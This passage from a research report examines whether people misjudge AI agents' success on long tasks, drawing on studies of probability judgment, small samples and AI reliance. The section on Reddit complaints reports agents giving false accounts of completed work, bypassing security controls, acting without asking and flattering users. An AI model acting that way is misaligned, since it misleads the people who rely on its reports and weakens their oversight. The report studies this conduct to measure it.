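Anchoring is only one explanation of why people overrate conjunctive events. Nilsson and colleagues favour the explanation that people take a weighted average of the two chances, with 80% of the weight on the less likely event. For events with chances of 95% and 80%, this gives 83%, while the correct answer is 76%. People who average will always rate a pair as at least as likely as the less likely event alone. In the second experiment, the weighted average predicted answers better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 students without the memory aid, but for only 10 of the 20 who had it.

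In *Is there something special with probabilities?*, Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) tested a slightly longer chain, a whiskey production line with four independent steps. Some students saw the chance that each step would be free of errors, for example 95%, 98%, 100% and 99%, and estimated the chance that the finished product would be error-free. The correct answer in this example is 92%, and the plain average is 98%. At first, the students overestimated the chance of an error-free product, as averaging predicts. Students who saw error rates instead underestimated the chance of at least one error.

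The students then made 60 practice judgments and saw the correct answer after each one. This removed most of the bias, but many of them still weren't multiplying. Those who worked with error rates mostly learned to add them up and report somewhat less than the total, which is nearly as accurate as multiplying. Some of those who worked with success rates seemed to multiply, but that group had only ten students.

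The students in Nilsson and colleagues' study still showed the bias after gaining experience. They had seen many single draws but never learned the right answer for a pair, whereas the students in the whiskey study learned the right answer for the whole line every time. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but it suggests that users will learn less from watching an agent's steps than from finding out how whole jobs turned out. Learning is also harder for users than it was for the whiskey students, who saw the exact probability after each judgment. A user sees only whether each job succeeded or failed, and may see few jobs.

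Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, argue that most people judge the chance of two events both happening by starting from the less likely one and adjusting up or down more or less at random, rather than by averaging. The other event plays no obvious part. In the report's earlier example, an agent has nineteen steps at 99% and one at 70%. Someone who applied this rule to all twenty steps would expect a success rate somewhere around 70%. Someone who took a plain average would expect 98%, and someone who added up the error rates would expect 51%. The product rule gives 58%.

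All these accounts assume that people use the wrong rule. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow probability theory but make random errors when recalling past events. Suppose that a person judges the chance of rain by counting remembered days on which it rained, and misreads each memory with probability d. If the true chance is P, the person's estimate will average

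(1 − 2d)P + d

This pulls estimates towards 50%. If d is 10%, a true chance of 95% becomes 86% on average, 36% becomes 39% and 0.6% becomes 10%. The random errors do not cancel out, because when an event nearly always happens, far more misreadings can lower the estimate than raise it.

The noise account implies that people will overestimate an agent's chance of success on tasks it completes less than half the time and underestimate it on tasks it usually completes. Under averaging, people who know the per-step rate will instead overestimate the agent's chance of success on every task of more than one step.

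Nilsson and colleagues' data give the noise account some support. Their students judged a 95% box at about 83% and a 20% box at 32%, the pull towards the middle that Costello and Watts predict. Costello and Watts also asked people for the chance of each of two events, the chance of both happening, and the chance of at least one happening. In probability theory, the chances of the two events add up to the same total as the chance of both plus the chance of at least one. People's individual estimates were biased, but on average the two totals matched closely. Costello and Watts argue that this would be a strange coincidence if people didn't follow probability theory.

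The match need not be a coincidence if people are averaging the two chances. Suppose they put 80% of the weight on the less likely event when judging whether both will happen, and 80% on the more likely event when judging whether at least one will. For chances of 30% and 60%, they would answer 36% and 54%, which add up to 90%, just as the original chances do. The sums match whenever the weights are mirrored like this, so this result alone doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

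Noise can't explain why most people preferred the seven draws to the single draw. With d at 10%, the average estimate for the seven draws rises only from the true 48% to 48.3%, while the estimate for the single draw stays at 50%, so the seven draws should still seem slightly worse. However, the noise account concerns remembered events rather than stated chances, and may not be meant for such gambles.

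The students with the memory aid are a better test of whether noise explains the errors. They judged the single boxes almost perfectly, putting an 85% box at 83% and a 65% box at 65%, which suggests their judgments contained little noise. They still overestimated the pairs by 8 points. The students who most often rated a pair above one of its parts were also the most consistent from one round to the next, whereas random errors should make people inconsistent. Noise probably explains much of the error in judging single events, but people also seem to combine chances by the wrong rule.

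### From short chains to long tasks

These experiments mostly used chains of two to seven events, but an agent's task may have hundreds of steps. The accounts' predictions differ more as the chain gets longer. A person who averages gives the same answer for 10 steps as for 500, so the overestimate grows until the true chance is close to zero. A person who adds up the error rates predicts 0% success for chains that the agent would still sometimes complete. Anchoring predicts an overestimate but not its size. An experimenter could test these accounts against each other by giving people the same per-step rate and asking about 5, 50 and 500 steps.

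A bigger difference is that the experimenters usually told people the chance of each event or let them observe it many times. The owner doesn't know the agent's per-step success rate and has probably never divided the invoice job into steps. If the owner judges the job as a whole, as Panko's students judged their spreadsheets, they may have no chances to combine and no 95% figure to anchor on. The owner could still be overconfident for other reasons, such as how well earlier jobs went or how professional the report looks.

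Appearance seems to affect confidence. Panko describes a study by Reithel and colleagues (1996) in which people looked at short and long spreadsheets, some well formatted and some poorly formatted. They had substantially more confidence in the long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in any of the others, although a longer spreadsheet has more cells that could be wrong. If people had been multiplying chances, or even adding them, the extra length would have lowered their confidence.

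The experiments with marbles and spinners compared people's estimates with the product rule, which is correct for independent draws but often too pessimistic about agents. On APIFlow-Bench's 20-subtask chains, excluding the two worlds where every model failed, the rule predicted 41% success and the models achieved 74%. Suppose someone had started from the success rate on single subtasks and lowered it only to 75%. They would have made the mistake Tversky and Kahneman describe, adjusting too little, but their estimate would have been within about one percentage point of the models' actual rate.

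## What a few successful runs can tell a user

A user who has never thought about single steps may still judge an agent by how earlier jobs went. Suppose the owner of the small firm tries the agent on ten small jobs of five steps each, such as finding an invoice and saving its total. The owner checks all fifty steps and finds them correct. An agent that gets 2% of steps wrong would still produce fifty correct steps in a row 36% of the time, so this result doesn't mean the agent never errs.

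### Two answers from fifty correct steps

One way to bound the agent's error rate is to find the rate at which fifty correct steps in a row would be very unlikely. If the per-step error rate is e and errors are independent, the chance of fifty correct steps is (1 − e)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when e is 5.8%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 5.8%.

The rule of three gives almost the same answer without a calculator. After n trials with no failures, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For fifty steps, that is 6%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

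At an error rate of 5.8% per step, the agent would finish a 50-step task 5% of the time. A 100-step task is twice as long, so the agent would finish it only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%).

The other approach is Bayesian. It considers every possible error rate and gives more weight to those that fit the record better. The owner needs a prior, a view of how likely each error rate was before the trial. A uniform prior treats all error rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the next step is correct is then 51/52, or 98%. If it is correct, the chance for the following step rises to 52/53, and so on. For 100 further steps, the chance is

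51/52 × 52/53 × … × 150/151 = 51/151 = 34%

The two answers differ because 0.25% assumes the worst error rate that the bound allows, while 34% is an average over all error rates. With the uniform prior, there is a 40% chance that the error rate is below 1%, and these low rates contribute over three quarters of the 34%. For a bet, 34% is the better figure because 0.25% is a lower limit, but 34% is still very uncertain. There is a 5% chance that the agent's true success rate on the long task is below 0.3%, and a 5% chance that it is above 90%.

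The table extends both calculations to longer records without an error.

| Correct steps observed | 95% upper bound on the error rate | 100-step success at that bound | Forecast with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.25% | 34% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% | 50% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 74% | 91% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 97% |

Engineers use the same arithmetic for safety-critical software. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* puts the requirement at 300 failure-free uses for 95% confidence that a function fails less than 1% of the time, and 3,000 for less than 0.1%. The owner would need about 570 flawless five-step jobs to be 95% confident that the agent can finish a 100-step task at least nine times in ten.

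With a uniform prior, a perfect record of any length implies roughly a 50% chance of another perfect record of the same length. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, apply this prior to someone who has lived near Mount Vesuvius for 20 years without an eruption. The calculated chance of another day without an eruption is 99.9%, but the chance of another 20 years without one is only about 50%.

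### How much the prior matters

A uniform prior is a strange choice for an agent on the market, because it assumes a 50% chance that the agent gets most steps wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that when no failure has occurred, different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to very different conclusions. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on very good and very bad agents, and would raise the owner's forecast from 34% to 58% on the same fifty steps.

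Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever real information is available. Suppose the owner knows that similar agents err on about 2% of steps, and gives this knowledge as much weight as 100 observed steps. The forecast chance of success on the long task is then 25% before the trial, and the ten flawless jobs raise it only to 36%.

They also warn against using an upper bound as a forecast. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if they used the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% if they used their best estimate of that rate. The upper bound was a cautious assumption about the test, but it made the danger to the child look smaller.

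*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several bounds together makes the result more pessimistic than the 95% level implies. If the owner's fifty steps were 25 readings and 25 matches, and the owner calculated a separate bound for each kind, the lower bound on the success rate of a long task with fifty of each would be 0.0006% instead of 0.25%.

### Why real trials are weaker evidence

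These calculations treat the fifty steps as a fair sample of the steps in the long task, but all fifty were among the first five steps of a job. A user can't tell from them whether the agent becomes less accurate by step 80, as some models did in tests by Sinha and colleagues, or whether it would catch an early mistake later on.

Users also tend to have good reasons to start with easy jobs, which are quick to check and in which mistakes do little harm. Suppose the agent errs on 0.5% of routine steps and 5% of difficult ones, and the small jobs contain only routine steps. The user then has a 78% chance of seeing a perfect record. At the routine error rate, the agent would finish a 100-step task 61% of the time. If 20 of the 100 steps are difficult, it will finish only 24% of the time. Running more small jobs wouldn't correct the 61% forecast, because it would only give a more precise estimate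 of the routine error rate.

A user learns less from successful runs on similar jobs than from the same number on varied jobs. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that a fault in a conventional program appears only on inputs that trigger it, and appears on them every time until someone fixes it. Agents are less predictable, but METR's example agent also failed some tasks every time. If an agent can't convert euros, a user won't find out from ten jobs with domestic invoices.

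An owner doing a quick check could easily miss an omitted invoice or a slightly wrong date and count the job as a success, so silent errors make the agent's record look better than it is. If the owner would notice only half of the agent's errors, fifty apparently correct steps are compatible with an error rate of almost 12%, and the uniform-prior forecast of success on the long task falls from 34% to 20%. If the owner would notice only one error in five, the forecast falls to 9%.

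The agent may also change between uses. If its developer replaced the model after the first thirty steps, only the last twenty come from the current version, and a forecast based on those alone is 17%. The new model may be better, in which case the old record understates its reliability. The owner may not know about the change.

Other people's successes are even less informative if users who saw failures don't report them. If 1,000 people each watched an agent with a 95% per-step success rate take 50 steps, about 77 would see no errors. All 77 could truthfully post about a perfect record, even though the agent would finish a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time.

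### Experiments on learning from samples

Even trained researchers can expect too much from a small sample. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked people at two psychology meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory with a z-score of 2.23, and to estimate the chance that 10 more subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, the chance would be just under 50%, because a group of 10 would have an average z-score of about 1.6, slightly below the threshold for significance.

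The title plays on the law of large numbers, which guarantees that large samples resemble the population they come from. People seem to expect the same of small samples. The respondents were two small groups answering a hypothetical question, but *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) found a similar bias in experiments that rewarded accuracy. Participants overestimated how often short series of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how often large samples would come out close to even. Users who think this way about agents would give too much weight to the results of ten jobs and too little to a benchmark with thousands.

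*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested how people choose when they have to discover a risk for themselves. The participants were 100 students at the Technion in Israel, who each faced three of six problems. One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise no loss. The gamble is slightly worse on average. It resembles delegating a job that usually goes well but causes a large loss when it doesn't.

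Half the students read the odds. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, seeing a random result each time, before choosing one to play for real money. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons. Across the six problems, the groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

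The students who used the buttons pressed them a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. A sample that small is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, the average is two losses each, but about 392 people will see one or none and about 323 will see three or more. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

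Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that this was almost entirely statistical rather than psychological. They had 46 students sample from buttons in the same way and then estimate the probabilities. The students' estimates closely matched what they had seen (median correlation 0.97), but the samples they had seen were unrepresentative. If the same is true of users, someone who remembers every job an agent has done could still misjudge the agent badly.

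A later meta-analysis supports much of this criticism. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between the two ways of learning was 9.7 percentage points, well below the original 36. When participants decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap but not the only one, because a gap remained when the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true ones.

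The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and much smaller when both were risky. The smaller gap is probably the better guide for the owner, because they could also make mistakes doing the invoices by hand.

People tend to overestimate rare events when asked how often they happen, as *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* notes, but usually give them too little weight when choosing. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses two explanations. Mentioning a rare event may make people give it more weight, and random errors may inflate their estimates, much as in Costello and Watts's account. A user might therefore say in a survey that the agent fails fairly often, yet delegate tasks to it as if it never did.

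A long run of good experiences can also weaken the effect of a warning. Hertwig and Wulff report that experience often outweighs a description of the risk, and that a warning influences people more before they start than after several safe experiences. Even experts may never see a rare harm. A doctor would have to give 3,466 measles, mumps and rubella vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing a seizure that affects 2 children in 10,000. If an agent destroyed important files in one job out of 1,000, a user who ran one job a day would need almost two years for an even chance of seeing it happen.

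These experiments only partly fit the owner's situation. The students drew from the same gamble they would later play, whereas the owner moves from five-step jobs to a much longer one, where failure may be the normal result rather than a rare event. The experiments explain why someone might overlook an agent's occasional slips on small jobs, but they did not test whether people realize how those slips accumulate over a longer one.

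### When one failure puts a user off

Experience can also make people too pessimistic. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) analyses the hot-stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, even a cold one. A user who gives up on an agent after a bad result gets no chance to find out that the result was unusual, whereas one who overrates the agent keeps using it and will probably discover the mistake.

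Suppose 100 business owners try an agent that succeeds on 80% of their jobs. Twenty see their first job fail, give up, and expect the agent to fail every time. The other 80 keep using it long enough to learn the true rate. The average expectation among all 100 is 64%, which is too low. A survey of current users would show an average of 80%, because it would leave out the 20 who quit.

A single failure is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds on 40% of jobs is only three times as likely to fail a given job as one that succeeds on 80%. Even so, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that participants used an AI tool less after seeing more errors. This reaction may fade if people have to keep using the tool. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision, but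 their risky driving increased again in the third month.

The length of the first job can therefore affect which mistake a user makes. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the twenty-step invoice job has a 64% chance of failing. An owner who starts with that job and gives up when it fails would also miss out on using the agent for five-step jobs, which it gets right 77% of the time.

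## Studies of how people judge and delegate to AI

Studies of AI users test people's expectations more directly than studies of marbles or spreadsheets do. But most measure trust or reliance rather than an expected success rate, and nearly all use single answers or short tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* is one of the most informative, because its 577 participants bet money on whether an AI tool would succeed.

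### Bids on an AI tool

Each participant first watched the tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written instruction. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts were wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with $0.50 for each one it drew correctly. A program picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them, so someone who thinks it has a 60% chance of drawing a diagram correctly should bid $0.30.

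| Errors in ten attempts | Bid that matches the record | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

The bids fell as errors rose, but far less than the record justified. The tool's observed success rate differed by 40 percentage points between the best and worst groups, while the chance of success implied by the bids differed by only 12. Some of this gap is reasonable because ten attempts are a small sample, but even with the uniform prior from the previous section, the forecast would drop from 83% to 50%.

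The low bids don't prove that participants expected the tool to fail about half the time. They had to write the instructions themselves, and they may have doubted their own wording, disliked the effort or wanted to avoid a loss. But if such reasons had lowered each bid by 40%, the bids would have been $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15, still a wider spread than that of the actual bids.

If the same pattern continued for worse tools, people would start to overvalue a tool once its success rate fell below about 40%, as it does on many long tasks. No group saw a tool that bad, so this is an extrapolation from three averages. That pattern would fit Costello and Watts's account, in which random errors pull people's estimates towards the middle.

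Participants recognized that more complex diagrams were harder. But the diagrams had only three to seven boxes, and nobody had to judge the chance that the tool would get a whole series right.

### From one answer to another

A user who has seen an agent find an invoice has to guess whether it can also match payments. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this kind of guess with single questions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 kinds of test.

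For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A statistical model trained on the judgments predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This should keep people from expecting too much, but only if they notice the errors.

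People also trusted the model on questions that only looked similar to ones they had seen it answer. In one case, they saw Llama 2 correctly track which positions soccer players in a match had swapped. They then became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 was the best match for a user willing to rely on any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, but the worst for a user who requires 99%, because people were too confident about the questions it got wrong. The differences at 99% were tiny, with scores from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best match, and all eight models are now old. Still, the 99% threshold is more relevant to long tasks, because an agent has to get nearly every step right.

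Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people generalize badly because they assume that problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT did better than people overall (82% correct against 67%), but its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though about half as strongly as they expected this of a person. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

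The diagram experiment only partly supports this. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, but made no significant difference to their bids.

Thinking of an agent as a person could make some long jobs look safer than they are. For example, copying figures from a hundred invoices is tedious for a person but not difficult, so an owner may see little risk in giving the job to an agent. Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this, since their problems had no meaningful length.

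They tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of problems whether they were easy or hard, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything if it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% if it appeared as a neutral "black box".

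Luck could account for some of these wrong choices. If a participant gave half of the 30 easy problems to the AI and half to people, the AI would do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time. But luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, because both had the same odds. A chatbot-like appearance seems to make it harder for participants to learn from results.

### Trust in an agent's plan

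*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to the owner's situation. The study gave 248 people an agent that wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Before the agent carried out the plan, participants said whether they trusted that it could lead to a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people who only watched. The trust figures follow from the published scores, which count a person as well calibrated for trusting a sound plan or distrusting a flawed one.

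| Task | Actions needed | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 4 | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 4 | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 4 | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | 2 | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | 2 | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 3 | Sound | 81% | 6% |

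On average, 87% of people trusted the plan and 54% of runs succeeded. People trusted flawed plans almost as often as sound ones, and their answers gave almost no warning of which tasks would fail. The 87% figure doesn't mean that people expected 87% of runs to succeed, because someone who gave every task a 60% chance could reasonably have said they trusted the plan each time.

In the same figures, success fell from about 97% on the two-action tasks to 41% on the four-action ones, while trust fell only from 91% to 86%. This is consistent with people paying too little attention to length, but the evidence is weak. The comparison covers only five tasks, and the three with four actions were the ones the researchers had deliberately chosen for their flawed plans, so the failures are better evidence about those plans than about length.

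People who watched the agent work missed some of its mistakes. In the currency task, the plan combined two exchanges into one step, and the agent made only one of them. About half of those watching still trusted the result.

Other participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, or do both. None of these options made their trust more accurate. Editing did some harm, because people changed plans that were already correct. On the alarm task, the success rate was 75% among those who could only edit the plan and 95% among those who only watched. Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, but even there success rose only from 6% to 23%.

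The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its success rates are far below what current agents would achieve on these tasks. People's reactions to a plausible plan may have changed less. A better model will probably write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to notice.

### First-time and experienced users

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people who often used chatbots but had never used an agent. Each spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with the commercial agents Operator and Manus. The participants knew little about what the agents could do and inferred it from the results.

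Such a picture is accurate only if the user interprets the results correctly. Fourteen of the 31 people encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users did not realize that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and so had no reason to think less of the agent.

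Participants spoke generously of the agents even when a task failed, perhaps partly because agents were new to them. But several also distrusted the agents. One intended to plan a trip by hand first and compare it with the agent's plan, and others worried about false information or didn't want to share their passwords. Shome and colleagues had picked simple tasks that they knew the agents could do. They did not ask participants what success rate they expected, so the study explains how a wrong expectation could arise but doesn't measure one.

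Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at people with much more experience. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had handled a job in a way its user didn't expect, and found 4,367 posts describing at least one. The 2.7% is a share of posts rather than tasks, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail. They also left out cases in which an agent wasn't capable of the work.

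The complaints fell into 23 kinds. The most common was an agent that kept running without making progress (15.4% of reported failures), followed by one that ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%). In another 10.3%, the agent gave a false account of what it had done. One agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that it had missed one. If each file counts as a step, the agent got 93% of steps right but still delivered a wrong result and reported it as complete.

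Over the 18 months of posts, the share of complaints about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell, while the share about wasted effort, endless running and stopping too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people had begun to delegate longer and more complex work, which gives such problems more chances to occur.

In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users each read and rated short scenarios of five kinds of failure. The kinds they considered more severe, such as bypassing a security control or taking a consequential action without asking, also tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). If these ratings are right, users' own records of an agent's failures will omit some of the worst ones.

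However, the ratings are opinions about how noticeable such failures are, and nobody tested whether users noticed them. People may also have judged a failure to be severe because they thought it would be hard to catch.

At the start of the survey, each person described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific case that counted as a failure in how the agent handled the job, and these cases covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. After reading the scenarios, people recognized many more. For example, 13 of the 16 who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it earlier. Users who judge an agent by the failures that come to mind may therefore expect too few. But the survey asked for only one experience, so people may have remembered other failures without reporting them.

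Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than users who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned how to deal with it. However, people can only report failures they noticed, which by itself would make experienced failures seem easier to notice. The survey also recruited frequent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience was unlikely to take part.

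### Forecasts and results

Studies by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux compared people's expectations with AI's actual performance, but only on single questions. METR tested forecasts about whole programming tasks in a 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews this trial and others from programming and medicine.

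The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. But they took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

This result is strong evidence that experienced people can misjudge what AI does for them even while using it. Each developer did a given task only once, with or without AI, and so had no direct comparison. A user who delegates a job likewise never finds out how long it would have taken by hand.

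But the trial measured how long tasks took, not how often the AI succeeded. According to Lobentanzer, the developers lost time because they had to review, debug and integrate the AI's code. A person could accurately predict how often an agent will succeed and still underestimate the work of checking its output. AI tools have also improved greatly since then, so a developer who made the same forecast today might be right.

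Doctors seem to be no better at judging how much time AI saves them. In a study of 252 physicians with an AI system that drafts their notes, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely to have saved time than those who didn't think so. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments in which about 500 participants did better with ChatGPT than without it, but overestimated how well they had done.

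Lobentanzer's review concludes that expectations before deployment systematically exceed results, but it includes an exception. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, programmers assigned the same small web server finished 56% faster with AI but estimated a gain of only about 35%. The 95% confidence interval for the true gain was 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been accurate.

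The review attributes the contrast with METR's trial to the complexity of the work. People may underrate AI on short, self-contained tasks and overrate it on complex ones, which would fit the hypothesis about long tasks. But the two trials also differed in their participants and tools, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Specialists sometimes doubt that an agent will succeed at a long task. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the researchers involved estimated the chance that an agent would produce a paper good enough to satisfy the people who did the original research. The middle answers were between 20% and 30%, although one person said 95%. If the agent failed, seven expected the cause to be a lack of creativity and judgment, and only one expected poor execution. They seem to have thought more about the hardest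 part of the job than about small errors adding up.

### Evidence that people expect too little

In other settings people give up on AI too easily. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. All the answers were useless, but some were about the right subject. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, a related answer might explain where to install it, while an unrelated one might give advice on baby food.

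Parents who saw the chatbot, Dewey, make odder mistakes lost much more trust in it than parents who saw more understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. A separate group of parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so many of those who turned it down probably underrated it. However, those parents had seen only a selection of its mistakes, whereas an agent's user normally sees successes as well.

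Some agent users keep checking everything. In a paraphrased post quoted by Mittal and colleagues, one user says, "I babysit most of [the agent]'s actions," and found this several times slower than doing the work alone. One of the experienced users in the survey always reviews the agent's changes to a program instead of trusting its summary. These users clearly don't expect the agent to finish long jobs unaided without mistakes, but checking alone doesn't prove low expectations. The owner of the small firm could expect 95% of reports to be right and still check them all to avoid paying a supplier twice.

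People have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For example, most forecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April.

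This is a different question from how reliable agents are now, since someone can underestimate next year's agents and still overestimate today's. Todd's comparison also relies heavily on benchmarks. There is a gap between benchmark results and real work, so a person could underestimate the scores and still expect too much of an agent on the job.

Rapid progress can still make users too pessimistic if they don't update their impressions. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Suppose a user found a year ago that agents completed a certain kind of job half the time. If the horizon for that work has grown tenfold, the success rate today would be about 84% under the Weibull curve for a typical agent, and a user who still expects 50% would be underrating agents.

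### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked users to estimate an agent's chance of success on tasks of increasing length and then compared their estimates with measured success rates. Some studies come close. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students delegated five everyday tasks to an agent, but the researchers focused on privacy, stakes and whether an action could be undone. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes forecasts of success on whole tasks, but made by AI agents rather than users.

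The experiment would not be difficult to run. It needs a job that can get longer without changing in kind, such as reconciling 5, 20 or 80 invoices. Each shorter job should be the first part of the longer ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses this design for chains of arithmetic, in which a 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step one. The model did worse on those 24 steps in the longer task on 65 of 100 problems, and better on 17. Length can therefore make each step harder as well as add steps, so the experimenters would have to measure the success rate at each length instead of calculating it.

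About 100 runs at each length would give success rates accurate to within ten percentage points. A run should count as a success only if every amount in the final report is right. This would avoid the problem in APIFlow-Bench, where agents could skip part of the chain. Document edits from DELEGATE-52 could serve as a second kind of job.

Participants would then answer a question such as "Out of 100 jobs like this, how many will the agent get completely right?", with a bonus for accuracy. Some should see only one length, because asking the same person about 5, 20 and 80 invoices hints that the answer should change. Others should see all three, to test whether they lower their estimates when the difference is obvious. If individual answers typically vary by 25 points, 200 people in each group would make each average accurate to within about 3.5 points.

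The experimenters should also vary what people know. One group could read only a description of the job, a second could watch five successful runs with 5 invoices, and a third could learn the agent's per-step success rate. The third group would test whether people combine probabilities as badly for agents as they do for marbles. If only the second group were too optimistic about 80 invoices, the likely cause would be their small, favourable sample rather than poor multiplication.

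Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of the 5-invoice jobs, 85% of the 20-invoice jobs and 60% of the 80-invoice jobs. Average answers of 90%, 85% and 80% would support the hypothesis, because people would have underrated the agent on the short job and overrated it on the long one. If the answers were too high by the same amount at every length, people would be overconfident about agents in general, not because of length. Someone who applied the product rule to the 95% would answer 81% for 20 invoices and 44% for 80, underrating the agent on both.

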